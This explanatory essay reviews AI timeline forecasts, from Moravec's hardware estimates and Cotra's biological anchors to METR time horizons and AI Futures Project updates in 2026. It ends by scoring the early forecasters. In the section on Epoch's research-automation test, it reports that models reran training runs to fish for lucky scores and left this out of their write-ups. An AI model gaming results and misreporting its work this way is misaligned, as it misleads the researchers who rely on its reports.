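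Carl Shulman defended hardware forecasts more directly in a comment on the essay. AI progress depends on computing power, time and researchers' work. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so Shulman thought computing power deserved the most attention. Hardware also contributes indirectly, because researchers with faster computers can run more experiments and develop algorithms that would be useless on slow ones.

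Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that algorithms can improve even when the number of researchers stays constant, because their discoveries accumulate. She asked whether anyone believed that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 given enough computing power.

Christiano had asked for measurements of this in chess. He compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a much later program. The later program could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power. With newer hardware, Fritz's own method could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware mattered far more than software. But Christiano added that software mattered more if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, because the old methods hardly improve with more computing power.

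Shulman and Kosoy are both right. Hardware is a major cause of progress, as Shulman argued, so forecasters shouldn't ignore it. But each method stops improving beyond a certain amount of computing power, and researchers need new methods to raise that limit. Kosoy was therefore also right that a forecaster who tracks only hardware can't tell when progress will next stall.

### Is the brain close to the best possible computer?

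Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a machine could be as intelligent as a person while doing less computation. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do almost everything in parallel. A fast serial computer can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. He also estimated that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of thermodynamics require.

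Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, disagreed. He agreed with Shulman that hardware is important and that Yudkowsky had made a straw man of Moravec's argument. But in his comment on the essay, he argued that conventional chips were approaching the physical limits for practical computers, and that the brain was at best at those same limits. If so, chips could not far surpass the brain, and hardware parity had either arrived or soon would, so the remaining uncertainty was about software.

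Yudkowsky's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, while Cannell's includes the extra energy a working computer needs to be fast and reliable and to send signals along wires. Existing hardware fits Cannell's view fairly well. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision FLOP/s and uses 700 watts, so on Carlsmith's middle estimate it matches the brain's speed with 35 times the power.

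But even if the brain uses energy almost perfectly, we can infer little from this about when AI will arrive. A company can supply a data centre with millions of times as much power as a brain uses. An efficient organ can also run an inefficient program, as Moravec's example of human arithmetic shows. Cannell thought that the important advances in algorithms change how quickly results improve with more computing power, and that this was Yudkowsky's main point. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that Cotra had spread her probability over too many anchors with little basis in engineering, and that most readers would simply look at the median.

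In the discussion of Cotra's 2022 update, one participant applied similar reasoning to learning. Using Moravec's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the participant calculated that a 30-year-old's brain has done about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. GPT-3 had used three times as many in training and was equivalent to perhaps a tenth of a brain, mainly the parts that handle language. By this estimate, the brain learned at least ten times more efficiently, but the two were close enough in efficiency for total computation to be a useful guide to ability. The participant thought that Moravec and Kurzweil's view that AI would gradually extend human culture had held up better than Yudkowsky's view that an AI would rewrite its own program.

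Another participant objected that a baby's brain is not a blank slate. If evolution did part of the training, counting from birth leaves out most of the computation. Someone replied with Moravec's and Kurzweil's point that the genome is too small to specify much of an adult brain. But the genome could still hold a good learning method that evolution needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find. Using the lifetime anchor means assuming that engineers can get an equally good method without repeating that search.

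They also disagreed about data. The first participant argued that people learn from at least a hundred times less data than a language model needs, but also estimated that a person takes in about 10<sup>15</sup> bits through the senses by the age of 30. Another participant pointed out that this is far more than any language model had received, and asked how people could then be the more efficient learners. The answer depends on how much watching the world helps a person to read, which nobody had measured.

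### What went wrong with 2050

Looking back in February 2026, Alexander thought Cotra had got most of the difficult parts right. She had expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, which it did, and had roughly predicted the boom in spending on data centres. But a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him.

Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had written that she "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the four main parts of her model. Her main source, a study of image-recognition programs, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on a broad one.

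Alexander explained that the mistake was probably in the opposite direction. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reduce the computation an AlexNet-level program needed, but they still had plenty to find at the frontier. Frontier algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed 1.3 times. Even without her adjustment, the study implies 1.7 times a year, which is much too slow.

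The consequences are clearest in what Alexander calls effective compute, the computation developers use multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. He drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model against data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

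Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best AI of 2020 used. The time to reach it is 12 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as forecast | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only algorithms | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, as measured | 11.7 | 2031 |

These dates are close to the full model's results. Davidson's version, which also allows AI to speed up AI research, gave 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he used the measured rates.

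The same arithmetic shows that little of the error came from the brain comparison. If Cotra's estimate of the computation needed were a thousand times too high or too low, the date would move by only 5.4 years at the forecast growth rate and 2.9 years at the measured one. Moravec had used this insensitivity to defend his own estimate, but it also means that the forecast depends mostly on the growth rates, which have nothing to do with biology. Alexander found that the result barely changed with only one anchor left, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days.

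Some critics had anticipated this. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He worried mainly about Moore's law, which turned out not to be the problem, but he also pointed out that little work had gone into the estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. If Cotra had used ranges, she would have given more weight to early dates.

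Alexander also judged the dispute with Yudkowsky. He noted that the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant had not appeared. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody would find better ones, and Alexander thought the first was happening. This verdict is reasonable for events up to early 2026, but 2030 is still a forecast. The world economy is not yet doubling every two and a half years, as it would with transformative AI, so nobody knows how much computation such AI needs.

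### Counting computation in 2026

Later estimates make algorithms look even more important. Ho and colleagues used their single scale of ability to measure how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level falls. They first compared models of different sizes that a company had trained in the same way, which shows how much ability extra computation adds. Any further improvement in the best models must come from better methods. On average, the computation needed fell about sixfold each year.

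This estimate is very uncertain. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data. Two gave rates of four and five times a year, and the third gave twenty. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that better methods help equally at every scale, but they lacked the data to test this.

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training. Companies usually keep such figures secret. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reply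 in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the figure doesn't cover all the models, so the largest may have used more.

10<sup>26</sup> FLOP equals a hundred human lifetimes of computation on Carlsmith's middle estimate and one lifetime at the top of his range. The lifetime anchor therefore implies either that developers passed the requirement years ago or that they are just reaching it, depending on the brain's computing rate, which neuroscientists still can't pin down.

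To compare 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with Cotra's other anchors, we have to convert it into 2020 terms, meaning the amount of computation that would have given the same result with the methods of 2020. If algorithms improved sixfold each year for six years:

10<sup>26</sup> × 6<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>26</sup> × 46,656 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP

That is more than a brain-sized network would need if each training example lasted one second, but much less than if each lasted an hour. The rate Cotra assumed would have given only about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

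The calculation assumes that the sixfold rate held from 2020 to 2026, applies to Anthropic's models and is the same at every scale. It also assumes that the methods of 2020 could have produced a 2026 model given enough computing power. The chess comparison suggests that this last assumption may be false, in which case no amount of computing power would have let 2020 methods match a 2026 model.

The result also changes enormously with the rate:

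| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate from Ho and colleagues) | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3-fold (Alexander's figure) | 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 6-fold (central estimate from Ho and colleagues) | 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 50-fold (highest estimate from Ho and colleagues) | 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> |

At the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, a 2026 model falls a thousand times short of the training compute for whichever of Cotra's brain-sized networks needs the least, while at the highest rate it nearly reaches the amount for the network that needs a year of experience per training example. An error in the estimated rate therefore matters more than Carlsmith's entire range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the brain's computing power. Only tests of what the models can do will show how close they are to human-level AI.

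## What replaced the early timelines, and how have both fared by late 2026?

Forecasters who want a date for human-level AI now mostly ask AI researchers, extrapolate test results, or model how quickly AI is taking over AI research. None of these methods needs an estimate of the brain's computing power. But forecasters still have to choose a level of ability and a rate of progress, as Moravec did.

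### Asking AI researchers

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some participants gave the years by which the chance of such AI would reach set levels, such as 10 or 50 per cent. Others gave the chance that it would exist by set years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

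The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, 738 researchers had put the 50 per cent point at 2060. That date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50 per cent point was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the researchers put the two 69 years apart, and either date could be quoted as their view.

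Surveys also go out of date. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website by 2028. Models can now do a week's programming, so that task looks modest.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a different measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of tasks it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

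METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form:

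*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

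In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast how long horizons would be by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest horizon at the time was about five hours, and that horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019. She guessed that the longest would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though with a range of 5.3 to 66. In November, after METR had added longer tasks, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

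To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to choose a target. If the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, reaching it takes log<sub>2</sub>(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings. AI would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2030 at the older rate of about seven months.

Nobody knows whether a working year is the right target. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. Most jobs are messier, and an experienced employee has context that a newcomer given one of METR's tasks lacks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

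If that gap stayed constant, it would shift a forecast by only about 18 months, because a 33-fold error is about five doublings at the current pace. Moravec could likewise be wrong about the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand and his forecast would shift by only 20 years. But Naam found that the gap was growing. In that case, the horizon for real work is doubling more slowly than the one METR measures, and a forecaster who uses METR's rate could be wrong by many years.

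Other critics have examined the statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some past doublings were easier than others, and future doublings may also vary in difficulty.

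### Modelling AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict what happens when AI takes over the work of improving AI. Its forecasts build on Good's intelligence explosion and Solomonoff's equations, but use data from AI companies.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how this might happen. In their scenario, AI takes over programming and then research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but the title was not a median forecast. Their medians were somewhat later because they placed much of the probability on a long tail of later dates.

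The group's model starts with an "automated coder", AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a simple version of the calculation. They define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, an automated coder at an uplift of 20, and a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months. The wait is therefore:

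5 × log<sub>2</sub>((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That leads to about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date would be November 2027. The employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they always do so by the same proportion, the growth rate is still right.

The full model is much more complicated. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by a METR researcher, counts 33 parameters in it. One parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and the researcher warned that it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly because people disagreed so much about this parameter, the AI Futures Project later gave more weight to uplift.

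Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's scenario. More data raised the estimate to about 75 per cent by July. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

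The forecasts moved again in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November.

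They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so useful that a company would dismiss all its human researchers before giving it up, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

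The group used several methods to get the new date. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group also ran its existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those runs reached a superhuman researcher by February 2027. But these runs were unlikely under the model, so they may contain unusual combinations of assumptions. When the group also required the speedup to be only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

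A forecast that moves by a year or more in three months can't have been very well founded, even if it moves in the right direction. The latest change also rests mainly on one report that outsiders cannot check. METR could share its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

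Cotra did not see the unredacted report either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her median for transformative AI had been about 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, though he allowed that one might still appear.

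### Can AI do research by itself?

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a more direct test of whether AI can replace researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique that would match one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

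Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its technique also made training much slower. After Epoch corrected for that, the figure was 15 per cent, and the improvement seemed to come from existing methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in the write-up, and Sol left it out. Researchers would have to check everything such a model reported, which would reduce the time it saves them.

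Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

Owen and Bye's evidence covers only one invention, and they noted that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. But other evidence is consistent with theirs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that tests of automated research mostly use narrow tasks with easily verified answers, and it concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do research without such a clear target.

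These failures are compatible with METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. To make research 20 times as fast, AI would have to do 95 per cent of the work. A company can therefore get a large speed-up from AI that can't complete a project alone, but an intelligence explosion depends on the parts that AI still does badly.

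### Shane Legg keeps his date

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, kept his brain-based forecast while AI risk writers were giving up theirs. He had taken from Kurzweil the idea that exponential growth in computing would make human-level AI possible within a few decades. He finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and went on to run part of it.

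In 2009 Legg predicted human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90 per cent chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a post on the blog Al Fin, quoted his reasons. Legg expected computers that do 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s to be commonplace by 2020, and concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle. He thought the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

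Legg thought the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with a system for reinforcement learning and several layers of abstraction for perception and action. But he did not expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex in time to help. He guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would build networks powerful enough to do the cortex's job by learning to model sequences of data at several levels.

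This was a good guess about how AI would develop. By 2019 developers were training large transformers to predict text, and they later added reinforcement learning. But the techniques Legg listed as promising, such as deep belief networks, were not the ones that succeeded.

At the end of 2011 Legg left his prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Measured from 2011, this distribution gives slightly less than even odds of human-level AI by the end of 2026, so its absence today is very weak evidence against the prediction. Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, describe pictures, play games and control a robot arm, came out in 2022,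 three years late, and lacked some of the abilities he had listed.

Legg repeated the date in a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, giving even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. He would accept an AI as minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of tests and teams of people with full access to the system then searched for months without finding a weakness.

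Legg has kept the same year, but it is hard to say whether he has kept the same forecast. Minimal AGI is an easier target than AI that can do anything a person can, and in 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term. Still, he chose his date long before the evidence became encouraging and did not change it afterwards.

Legg accepted much of the Singularity Institute's worry about AI but kept a forecast of the kind that Yudkowsky had come to reject. He had won a prize from the institute, and in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He therefore doesn't fit a simple division between risk writers who dropped the early timelines and AI developers who kept them.

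### What can AI do in December 2026?

The best models can finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person days. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and can work in large teams of agents. They also solve math problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

Models are weaker when nobody can quickly check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results, which included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. Models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

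The unevenness plausibly arises because reinforcement learning needs a score. A computer can score a program or a formal proof in seconds, but it may take months or years to find out whether a new research direction was good.

Ordinary office work also remains difficult. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

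AI is far beyond human ability in some kinds of intellectual work, but it has not yet reached human level, which would mean being able to do nearly every cognitive task that a person can. It is even further from Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### Checking Moravec's hardware

Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in the 2020s. By Nvidia's specifications, its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card does about that many on 32-bit numbers. It launched in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. If the $1,000 isn't adjusted for inflation, it buys the $999 RTX 5080, which does a little over half as many operations on 32-bit numbers but passes 10<sup>14</sup> per second on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most neural networks.

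The forecast was remarkably accurate for one made almost 30 years ahead. The comparison is inexact because shops have often charged more than the list price, the card needs a computer to run in, and its operations are not the same as Moravec's instructions. But even if these differences added up to a fourfold error, that would be only two doublings.

Moravec was much less accurate about memory than about speed. The RTX 5090, released in 2025, reaches his estimate of the brain's speed but has only 32,000 megabytes of memory. His estimate for a brain was 100 million megabytes, about 3,000 times as much. The largest language models do not fit on the card, and the ones that do fit are well short of human-level.

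### Scoring the early forecasts

The early forecasters made separate claims about computing power, about how people would build the machine and about when it would arrive. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the others:

| Forecaster | Computing power | Route | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Too early: a billion pulses per second by about 1980 (ordinary computers got there around 2000) | Mostly right: a huge parallel network that learns by adjusting its connections | Missed: by 2000 |
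| Solomonoff, 1985 | Mixed: his starting price for brain-sized hardware was far too low, but prices fell faster than he assumed | Partly right: nobody found his general theory, but AI is speeding up AI research | Open: runaway growth by about 2036 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Right, on Moravec's estimate: parity between 2002 and 2032 | Hard to score: he named four, and AI on computers is well ahead | Missed for 2023; his outer limit of 2030 is open |
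| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Right: 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second by late 2021 (a supercomputer passed this in 2018) | Undecided: AI researchers that keep doubling their own speed | Missed: about 2025 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Right: 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000 in the 2020s | Mostly wrong: robots with modules that people program | Open: about 2030 to 2050 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Right: supercomputers at 10<sup>14</sup> by 2008 and 10<sup>17</sup> by 2024 | Partly right: a simple learning rule, but not one copied from the brain | Open: 2033, which he later called less than 50 per cent likely |
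| Kurzweil, 2005 | Too early: 10<sup>16</sup> for $1,000 by about 2020 to 2023 | Wrong: models of each brain region, based on scans | Open: 2029 for the Turing test, 2045 for the singularity |
| Legg, 2009 | Too early: 10<sup>18</sup> commonplace by 2020 (the first such machine came in 2022) | Mostly right: machine learning fills the role of the cortex | Open: 2025 to 2028, with an outer limit of 2036 |

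The forecasters did best on hardware, where even those who were too early were mostly wrong by years rather than generations. They were worse at predicting how AI would be built, and an accurate hardware forecast did not imply an accurate idea of the method. Moravec predicted the price of computing almost exactly but expected programmers to write most of the robot's mind. I. J. Good had no useful trend to extrapolate, but he described something much closer to a modern neural network.

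Six of the eight still have a date that could come true. Legg's range ends in 2028, and Kurzweil's Turing test is due in 2029. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute chats took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. But the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor require two-hour interviews, which give a model far more time to make a revealing mistake. Vinge's limit is 2030, Bostrom's date is 2033 and Solomonoff's is about 2036.

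Several of these forecasters will look accurate if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. If the researchers surveyed in 2023 are right about 2047, only Moravec's latest date for human-level AI will hold. Kurzweil's date for the singularity could also hold, but only if the singularity came before human-level AI, which he did not expect.

### Luck and forgotten forecasts

Eight famous forecasters are a poor sample. People still read Moravec and Kurzweil partly because their dates have not yet passed without the predicted result, whereas few people read Herbert Simon for his prediction that machines would do all human work by 1985. Suppose 60 people had each picked one of the 20 five-year periods between 1980 and 2080 at random. About three of them would be right, whichever period was correct. If later readers remembered only those three, they would conclude that early forecasters had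 been very perceptive.

The same selection happens within one person's work. Moravec first predicted that human-level machines would arrive in the mid-1980s, then around 2000, and later around 2030. Yudkowsky's guesses in the 1990s included 2020 and 2025. Someone who keeps moving a date has several chances to be right, and admirers tend to quote the date that looks best. Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 are fairer tests because neither man has moved his date much.

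Even a correct date would not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. Kurzweil reached 2029 by assuming that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and nobody has one. If a language model passes his test in 2029, it will have done so by a route he did not use to calculate the date. His defenders can answer that he expected cheap computing to make some route work, and that the details mattered less. That is a reasonable defence of the general idea, but if any route will do, it doesn't explain why the year should be 2029 instead of 2019 or 2049.

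A forecaster's intermediate predictions are better evidence, because they test the reasoning before the final date arrives. Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns by 2012, but they did not. Moravec's lizardlike robots did not arrive by 2010. Legg's proto-AGI came about three years late, in roughly the form he had described. The AI Futures Project has made such predictions easier to check by publishing figures that anyone can compare with events every few months, although its forecasts now apply only if companies go as fast as they can. If companies slow down on purpose and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.
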